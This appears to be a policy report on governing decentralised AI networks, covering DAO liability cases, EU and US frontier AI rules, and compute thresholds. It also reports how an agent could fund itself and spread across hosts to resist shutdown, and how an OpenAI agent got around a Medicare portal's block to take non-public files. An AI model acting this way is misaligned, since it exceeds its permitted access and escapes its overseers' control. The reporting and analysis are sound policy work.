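The need for expensive hardware prevents some kinds of misuse better than others. Long reports that Petals, which pools volunteers' machines, can run a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens a second, or roughly four or five words. That is far too slow for a public service with thousands of users, but fast enough to produce 2,000 words of instructions for making a weapon in about eight minutes. Expensive hardware would be a greater obstacle to a fraud operation that needed to hold a million conversations at once.

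People can also rent processors they can't buy. At the price Cruz gives, renting eight of the processors that Covenant AI's participants used costs about $50 an hour. A cloud company could refuse to run a dangerous model, but it would have to know which customers were using it. Users could also avoid cloud companies by splitting a model across many ordinary machines, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious place to intervene. Their objection is a good reason to expect that authorities can restrict mass use for now, but it gives less reason to expect that they can stop a small group of determined users.

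### Where authorities could interrupt a network today

Most existing networks depend on people or companies that could interrupt them. The table lists what each could do and what would probably survive.

| Who could act | What they could stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of the network's keys | Payments and shared coordination, by pausing the chain or changing its rules | Machines already running the model, and private copies |
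| Validators that produce blocks | New transactions, by refusing to process them | The same machines and copies |
| Validators that score work | Rewards for a harmful task, by giving it low scores | Work that someone pays for in another way |
| Cloud and storage hosts | Machines and files on their own systems | Machines at home or with other hosts |
| Model repositories | New downloads from their sites | Existing copies and downloads from elsewhere |
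| User-facing sites and apps | Access for most ordinary users | Users who can connect to the network directly |
| Token exchanges | Easy conversion of rewards into ordinary money | Private trades, and participants who don't need the money |

Key holders usually have the most power. On Bittensor, two members of the Triumvirate can pause the chain, and the halt of July 2024 showed how quickly its organisers can stop transactions. Approved block producers with a third of the voting weight could also stop the chain by refusing to support new blocks. Scoring validators have a narrower power. They can make a harmful task unprofitable without interrupting other work, but only if validators with enough stake cooperate.

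A host's power to interrupt a training run depends on how much of the network uses it. Cloudflare could have interrupted the whole Covenant-72B run, at least briefly, but closing one participant's cloud account would have made little difference. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines from large cloud providers and smaller rental markets, so authorities would need several companies to act together.

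Repositories and user-facing sites can do the most to reduce casual use. After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, in August 2022, its main website went offline and the code-hosting site GitHub removed its code. The smart contracts kept running on the blockchain, and people with the necessary skill could still use them. Unlike those contracts, an AI network needs a continuous supply of expensive processors, which is an important weakness.

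That is why token exchanges matter, although action by them would take longer to have an effect. A participant who rents processors at $50 an hour needs $1,200 a day in ordinary money to pay the bill. If exchanges refused to trade the network's token, many participants would probably leave within days or weeks. Those who owned their hardware, had savings or believed in the project could hold out longer.

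A network that lost its gatekeeper might also shrink without anyone switching off a machine. During Pluralis-8B's run, a machine left about every 95 minutes. At that rate, 60 machines would be gone in about four days if nobody replaced them. The decline would be slower if a few unreliable machines accounted for most of the departures, or if the company kept its own machines running.

### AI agents with their own money

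An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as browsing websites or running programs. It can hold cryptocurrency because a wallet requires only a secret key, and no bank checks who the owner is. In principle, an agent could earn money, rent a server, install an open-weight model there and keep itself running after its creator had lost interest. Unlike Long's network, it would not need participants to contribute computers.

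The best-known agent with money of its own is probably Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey created. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and it later promoted a token that people traded for hundreds of millions of dollars. Truth Terminal showed that a chatbot could attract money, but Ayrey ran it and controlled its wallet, so it did not show that a chatbot could support itself without a person.

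The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the necessary skills in 2025 with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models could rent computers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then and may no longer have these problems. Even so, passing separate tests would not show that an agent could cover its own costs for months while people tried to stop it.

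Well-documented examples of agents staying independent for long are hard to find. An agent would have to earn more than it spent on computing, while competing with people who could run the same model and keep the profit. Renting eight processors for a total of $50 an hour would cost it about $36,000 a month. A smaller model would cost much less to run but would probably be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

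An agent that runs on a rented server is also easier to stop than a model on privately owned hardware, because the host can switch off the server. An agent with copies at several hosts would be harder to remove, because each host would have to recognise its copy, and a server running a common open-weight model may look much like any other customer's.

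## Who is legally responsible when a DAO-run AI system does harm?

People injured by a DAO-run AI system who want compensation will need someone to sue. Courts don't seem to have decided any cases about such a system yet. This isn't surprising, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream AI developers have not yet seriously adopted decentralised governance. The closest cases concern financial services, and three of the most important come from federal trial courts in California.

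### Suing a DAO that has no legal form

Many DAOs have never registered as a legal entity. A claimant can argue that such a DAO is an unincorporated association, which is a group that people can sue under its own name, or a general partnership, which is a business that two or more people run together for profit. Being treated as a partnership is much more dangerous for the members because, as Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* explains, each general partner is by default personally liable for all the partnership's debts. If the partnership owes $1 million, the creditor can collect the whole sum from one partner, who then has to pursue the others. Under California law, people can become partners without intending to.

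Two of the cases concern the business behind the bZx Protocol, software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean founded the company, which handed control to a DAO in August 2021. Kistner said on a public call that the founders would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply, because "we've given it all to the community".

Three months later, a thief emailed one of the developers a Word document containing malware and stole a key that opened users' accounts on two of the three blockchains the service used. Users lost about $55 million. The DAO offered victims "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

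In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California), nineteen users who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence. The 2023 ruling is on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before any evidence is heard. At this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and asks only whether it would support a claim.

California law usually doesn't compensate people for carelessness that costs them only money. The main exception is when the parties have a "special relationship". Courts weigh six factors to decide whether one exists, including how foreseeable the harm was and whether liability would help prevent more of it. The judge thought the factors favoured the users, partly because thieves had already attacked the service three times. He also found it plausible that everyone who held the DAO's tokens was a partner. He let the claims proceed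 against Kistner and two investment companies. He dismissed the claims against the founders' own companies, because the users had not alleged that either one held tokens or helped run the DAO, and those against Bean on a separate ground.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued the DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, for running an illegal trading platform. Nobody defended the case, so the CFTC won by default. Anyone who defended it would have risked identifying themselves as a member, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), the judge classified the DAO as an unincorporated association, which made it a "person" under US commodities law. He had authority over it partly because some token holders had voted while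 in the United States.

The order required the DAO to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and to close its website. It also covered companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name (CFTC, 2023). This made the order enforceable even if no member obeyed it.

Lido DAO, a much larger business, pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it in return for part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of the DAO's own tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO because it had never registered the tokens as securities. The founders were abroad or impossible to find, so he also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

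In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Vince Chhabria allowed a lawsuit to continue against Lido and three of the four investment firms that Samuels had sued. The company Dolphin CL had argued that Lido was only software and so could not be sued. The judge disagreed because Samuels had described an organisation with a treasury, votes and more than 70 employees. Of the three firms, Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

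| | bZx | Ooki | Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Careless security | Illegal trading platform | Unregistered securities |
| Stage | Motion to dismiss, March 2023 | Default judgment, June 2023 | Motion to dismiss, November 2024 |
| Legal status of the DAO | Plausibly a general partnership | Unincorporated association | Plausibly a general partnership |
| Who became exposed | Potentially every token holder | The DAO itself | Holders who could take a meaningful part in running it |

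A small token holder who never votes could be a partner under the reasoning in the bZx case, but probably not under Samuels's theory in the Lido case. Neither ruling settles the question, because both only allowed a case to continue and federal trial courts don't bind one another. Judge Chhabria also said in the Lido case that the evidence might eventually show a narrower partnership of only the founders, or a wider one of all token holders.

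DL News reported that Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, objected that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. This overstates the ruling, which dismissed Robot Ventures from the case despite its public praise for Lido. But he has a point about incentives, because if taking part creates liability, a holder who proposes a safety test faces more legal risk than one who ignores the network and collects the profits.

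### Tornado Cash

The argument that a service is only software did better in the litigation over Tornado Cash, because much of that service ran without anyone in charge. The US Treasury's 2022 sanctions relied on a power to block property. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that smart contracts nobody can change are not property, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

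The ruling would probably give little protection to most of today's AI networks. Two key holders can rewrite Bittensor's software, whereas those contracts could not be changed. A network's tokens, processors and bank accounts are also ordinary property, even if its code is not. Model weights that thousands of people have copied are the best candidate for similar treatment, but even then the court's reasoning would not cover the people who made or used them.

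In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges. In August 2026, with Storm's request for an acquittal still pending, Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, as reported in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, Storm faces up to five years in prison whatever happens at the retrial, unless a court overturns his existing conviction. A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months, and he appealed.

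Part of the dispute is about control. Allen and colleagues note that since 2013, US Treasury guidance has treated people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not those who only use it. Storm's lawyers argued that he never controlled customers' money. The DeFi Education Fund warned that his conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. Congress has considered bills to protect developers, one of which passed the House of Representatives in July 2025.

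Storm's conviction is a weak precedent for AI, because AI developers don't need a money transmitter's licence. The charges that divided the jury are more relevant, since they depend on whether he knowingly joined a scheme to help criminals. Someone who kept running an AI service after learning that fraudsters relied on it could face a similar accusation. Prosecutors would still have to prove every element of an existing crime. In November 2026, another New York judge ruled for two brothers accused of taking $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds. The government had not shown that they used lies or deception (Villani, 2026, *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case*).

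### What a legal wrapper protects

A DAO's members can reduce their risk by forming a legal wrapper, an organisation that holds property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits on the DAO's behalf. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions two state laws written for DAOs, in Wyoming and Utah. In 2024 Wyoming added another option, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It must have at least 100 members and a shared nonprofit purpose. It can earn money and pay people reasonably for their work, but can't distribute profits as dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025.

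Such an association is legally separate from its members. Someone it injures can claim against its assets, but can't make a member pay merely for being a member. Members remain liable for their own actions. A member who knowingly wrote dangerous code could still face a lawsuit, and the association's separate legal status would not be a defence to a criminal charge.

The wrapper helps victims only if it has money and some control over the system. Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies (2026), in *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, warn banks that a wrapper without control of the software provides accountability "only in form". Suppose a court orders a wrapper to withdraw a dangerous model, but three anonymous key holders control the network. The wrapper's directors could be willing to obey but unable to. The wrapper's own account might hold $50,000 while the DAO's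 treasury holds $50 million in a smart contract that the directors can't access.

Setting up a legal entity may not protect a DAO's members from liability. Lido's founders had set up companies to run a website, but those companies stated in their documents that they did not control Lido. Judge Chhabria therefore saw no reason to think the companies had replaced the partnership.

A DAO may be slow to fix a problem even when its members want to. In 2021 Compound's token holders approved an upgrade with a bug that put an estimated $80 million to $90 million of tokens at risk of going to the wrong people. Nobody could correct it immediately because the repair needed another vote. Even if a court had ordered a legal wrapper to fix the bug, the repair might have had to wait for the same vote.

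Plöschberger and colleagues suggest asking what the legal entity can actually decide. Bittensor's Opentensor Foundation would do fairly well on this test because it holds the network's keys, at least until it carries out its plan to dissolve. They don't think lacking a legal entity is necessarily a fault. Bitcoin has no legal entity that could admit or expel anyone, which protects people's freedom to take part.

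### Who is the provider under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these problems by placing duties on a model's "provider". This is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Someone who only supplies computers for the training is not a provider.

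The European Commission says in its July 2025 guidelines that the provider in a joint project will usually be the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. Covenant AI ran the Covenant-72B project and published the result, so it was probably the model's provider if it made the model available in the EU. The people who contributed computing power were probably not providers.

The answer is much less clear for a network with no coordinator, and no court has decided the question. The words "other body" might cover an unregistered DAO, but the Commission would still need someone to answer its questions and pay its fines. It might instead look for the people who published the model or controlled the name it appeared under.

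The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Covenant-72B took nearly five times that. The provider of such a model normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
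- publish a summary of the training material.

The open-source exemption removes the first two obligations if the provider publishes the weights and details of the model's design, and lets people freely use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which presumably include any above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A provider can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. Paying contributors in tokens probably doesn't count, because it is an expense, but charging users tokens for access might.

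A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative keeps the required documents and deals with regulators. A DAO might struggle to find a representative, because the appointment must be in writing and a careful lawyer would want to know who was signing for the DAO.

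The AI Act can lead to fines but gives victims no right to compensation. Victims can seek compensation under national negligence law or the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Covenant-72B came out before that date, so that release would fall under the old rules, and it was doubtful whether those counted software as a product.

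The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the software's defects. The directive doesn't mention tokens, so whether a token network counts as commercial is an open question. The share of new tokens that goes to a Bittensor subnet's owner looks more like business income than income from a hobby.

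The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, so the directive would not compensate the users who lost money in the bZx theft.

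### One harm and six possible defendants

Suppose a subnet on a token network trains a model to answer medical questions. The subnet's owner writes a scoring formula that rewards complete answers but never checks drug doses. Twenty contributors supply equal amounts of computing power. A health company downloads the finished model from a hosting site and builds it into an app, which it sells in California and Germany in 2027. The app tells one customer in each place to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. Each suffers permanent liver damage and $2 million in losses.

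The basic rules that follow are settled, but how they apply to a token network has to be inferred. The customers start in a better position than the bZx users because they were physically injured, and California's general duty of care covers physical injuries without requiring a special relationship.

The **deployer**, here the health company, is the obvious defendant. (Under the AI Act it would probably be the app's "provider", and "deployer" would mean an organisation that used the app, such as a clinic.) The company owes its customers a duty not to endanger them, the messages in the app show what it told them, and it probably has assets or insurance. The German customer could sue under the directive without proving carelessness. The company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the free model, since it chose to build the model into its product. In California it is less settled whether the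 same strict rules apply to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot service Character.AI to go ahead.

If the company is bankrupt, the next best person to sue is the subnet owner, who chose the task and the scoring. Someone who pays for medical answers can foresee that patients will follow them, so a court could well find a duty to test for dangerous doses. The customers would have to show that such a test would have caught the error. The network's public record might help them, because it would show exactly what the scoring formula rewarded. Identifying the owner is more likely to be the obstacle, since the record may lead only to an anonymous account, and a judgment against an unknown person is hard to collect.

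A validator who simply ran the owner's formula has a reasonable defence, but that defence is much weaker if the validator saw the dangerous answers and kept rewarding them. Causation would be hard to prove because the network combines validators' scores. If three validators with equal stakes all scored a model highly, and any two were enough to get it accepted, each could say that its own score made no difference. California courts ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, partly to stop defendants from escaping liability this way. Professional validators may have large stakes, but a court could seize those stakes only if someone with the keys cooperated.

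**The compute contributors** have the weakest duty, since they did little more than run the training software on their processors. Causation would also be hard to prove. If one contributor's faulty changes caused the error and nobody can tell whose they were, the chance that any particular contributor was responsible is 5%, far below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil claim normally requires.

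California has relaxed this rule before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), its supreme court let a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made it. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its share of the market. If a court treated the 20 contributors similarly, each would owe 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. But all the manufacturers in that case had sold a dangerous drug, whereas 19 of the 20 contributors had done nothing wrong, so a court would probably refuse to extend the exception to them. If the customers could identify a contributor who deliberately sabotaged the model, that contributor would be liable.

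To recover from **the token holders**, the customers wouldn't need to prove that a particular holder caused the harm. If the DAO was a partnership and was itself liable, each partner, even one with 0.1% of the tokens, would owe the California customer the full $2 million. A wealthy investment fund that held tokens would be the natural target. Under Samuels's theory, the customer would have to show that the fund could take a meaningful part in running the network.

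Token holders face more legal risk when a network gives them real votes. Bittensor's stakers can't vote on the rules, so they have a good argument that they aren't partners, and a claimant would do better to pursue the people who hold the network's keys. Those people have control and may know about the danger, but the law doesn't generally require people to prevent harm that others cause. Courts haven't tested whether controlling a network's keys creates such a duty.

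**The host**, the site that stored the model, is probably the easiest defendant to find and may be the richest, but it has strong legal protection. In the EU, a host is generally not liable for illegal material a user stores unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. US law protects websites from many claims over content other people provide, though courts haven't settled how this applies to AI models. If the site had received a detailed warning about the doses and left the model up, the German customer would have a better case.

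Victims who win a judgment against the DAO itself might not recover all their losses. If its treasury held $10 million of its own tokens and their price fell 80% after the news, it would have $2 million left to cover $4 million of losses, and selling the tokens quickly would lower the price further. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims from public schemes when nobody can pay, but doesn't require them to.

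The customers would be much worse off if they had downloaded the model and run it themselves, because there would be no health company to sue. The German customer could still use the directive if the network counted as commercial, but would have to find its developer. If the model was a genuine volunteer project, both customers would have to prove negligence by people they might never identify.

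## What falls between differing national and state rules?

Lawsuits over a faulty AI system start after somebody has been hurt. Regulators try to act earlier, but whether their rules apply to a developer depends on where it offers its model, how much computing went into training it, and sometimes how much money the company makes. A developer can therefore have duties to several governments for the same model, or to none.

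### The rules at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 but left those for general-purpose models in place.

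California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. Both acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

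| Rules | Trigger | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU (above roughly 10²³ FLOP), with extra duties above 10²⁵ | Documentation; above 10²⁵, also testing for and reducing systemic risks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
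| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publishing a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
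| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, if the system is also highly advanced and could widely affect safety or rights | Assessing and reducing risks, and monitoring for incidents | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT |
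| China's rules | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Controlling content; a security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |

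The Illinois reporting deadline comes from the version of the bill that the state Senate passed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the signed law's penalties and the date of its first audits.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The American fines could add up if a company broke several duties, but a large developer might well find it cheaper to pay a Californian fine than to delay a product by a week.

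### Three models against the triggers

Suppose three models took 4.8 × 10²³ (the same as Covenant-72B), 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table shows the duties that apply to each model if its developer offers it in all of these places.

| Rules | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose duties, with fewer for open-source models | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties |
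| The three US states, revenue up to $500 million | None | None | A basic transparency report and incident reports |
| The three US states, revenue above $500 million | None | None | Also a safety framework, risk summaries and, in Illinois, audits |
| South Korea's safety duty | None | None | Yes, if the system also meets the other tests |
| China | The usual duties for a public service | The usual duties for a public service | The usual duties for a public service |
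| UK | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |

The rules differ most clearly for the middle model. In the EU, its developer has to test it for systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, none of the three state laws applies to it, even if its developer is one of the richest companies in the world.

Revenue affects which rules apply only for the largest model. A company with $400 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report about that model and report serious incidents to the states. But the fines for breaking these duties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so this company could ignore the duties without risking those fines.

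A token network could benefit from differences between state rules. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, which could cover an unregistered DAO. If 20 contributors each supplied 10²⁵ FLOP to a joint training run, the group would have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and could count as a frontier developer. California's frontier AI chapter has no such definition, so a contributor there could argue that no single person had crossed the threshold. In all three states, the network would probably avoid the heavier duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. It is unclear whether newly issued tokens would count as revenue.

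Where a model is available often matters more than where its developer is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it applies to a Texan company with customers in Manhattan. The EU's rules apply to foreign providers that put their models on the European market. China's rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally.

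### What a compute threshold can miss

Legislators chose computing power as a trigger partly because a developer can estimate it before training and others can check it afterwards. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They also argue that a threshold should be a filter for selecting models for closer examination, and that there should be a procedure for updating the threshold.

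Better training methods are one reason to update a threshold. Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a company that trains a "teacher" above 10²⁵ FLOP, never offers it in Europe, and then uses it to train a nearly equally capable "student" below the threshold. The EU partly addresses this because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. The three American states have no equivalent in their definitions of a frontier model.

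Harned also mentions an experiment in which a combination of six openly available models beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a test of following instructions. Each of the six was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A law based on the training compute of individual models could miss such a combination.

Fine-tuning leaves another gap, especially for open-weight models. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a group of volunteers spends 10²² FLOP removing its safeguards. The company is a frontier developer under California's definition, but the volunteers probably aren't, because the definition depends on how much computing they used themselves. European guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing. The volunteers used 1/20,000 of it, but they may have made the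 model far more dangerous.

California's legislators anticipated some of this. They acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. They also required a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt any changes.

### Washington against the states

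The federal government has tried for more than a year to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

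In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people use their products illegally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and risked fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Both the freeze on state regulation and the audits would have expired after three years.

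Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and originally barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making it a minimum standard that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a minimum standard more likely than a ban.

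By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the three states' rules. The White House Accord doesn't override them either, since it is voluntary. But federal pressure may have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC says the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

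A well-enforced federal minimum standard would close some gaps, particularly in the 47 states without a law on this template, while banning state laws without replacing them would widen those gaps. The June draft falls between the two. It would have required audited safety plans nationwide, but prevented states from responding to new dangers in how companies build AI until at least 2029.

### The Medicare portal

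In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

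This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. Documents that the Australian government released on 23 November make it possible to follow what came next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates:

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
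| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems, had the warning, but the prime minister's office did not |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 am to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

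OpenAI probably had no duty under an AI law to tell Australia. Australia had no such law, although TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported that a Senate committee had recommended one in 2024. Australia's general data breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds personal information, and the files do not seem to have contained personal information.

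California's law was in force, and OpenAI is based there, but the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion into a statistics portal does not seem to qualify. The EU requires reports of serious incidents such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. That requirement would also have been hard to apply to an unreleased model that entered a website in Australia.

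Even if California's definition had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. California's law allows the state to pass such a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's law will allow its office to pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones.

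A duty to notify the victim within California's deadline would have required OpenAI to write by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Under New York's deadline, the date would have been about 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, since both periods begin when a developer learns what happened. Those weeks were probably the longest stage of the delay, so a duty to monitor agents during tests could be at least as useful as a shorter deadline.

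A parliamentary committee that was already examining AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

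OpenAI has since changed its practice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon told the committee the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. He also supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI's recent embarrassment gave him a reason to say so, but a clear duty would also mean the company no longer had to guess whom to tell and when.

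The documents from November show that officials rated the breach as "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said that it had no regulatory implications. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Nobody had told Australia's new AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it on 19 September. In October the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken existing Australian law, and no legal finding seems to have followed. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

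### Gaps, conflicts, duplicates and weak enforcement

No AI rule required the company to tell the victim of the Medicare breach, which left a **gap** in regulation. Gaps are the most dangerous result of fragmented regulation because people may not notice them until something goes wrong. The developer of the 2 × 10²⁵ model falls into another gap in the United States, as do volunteers who remove the safeguards from a frontier model.

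Two rules **conflict** when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that require age checks but restrict the personal information needed for them. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers warned some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. This complaint is fair for online services but has less force against the frontier laws, because a company can satisfy both California and New York by following the stricter one.

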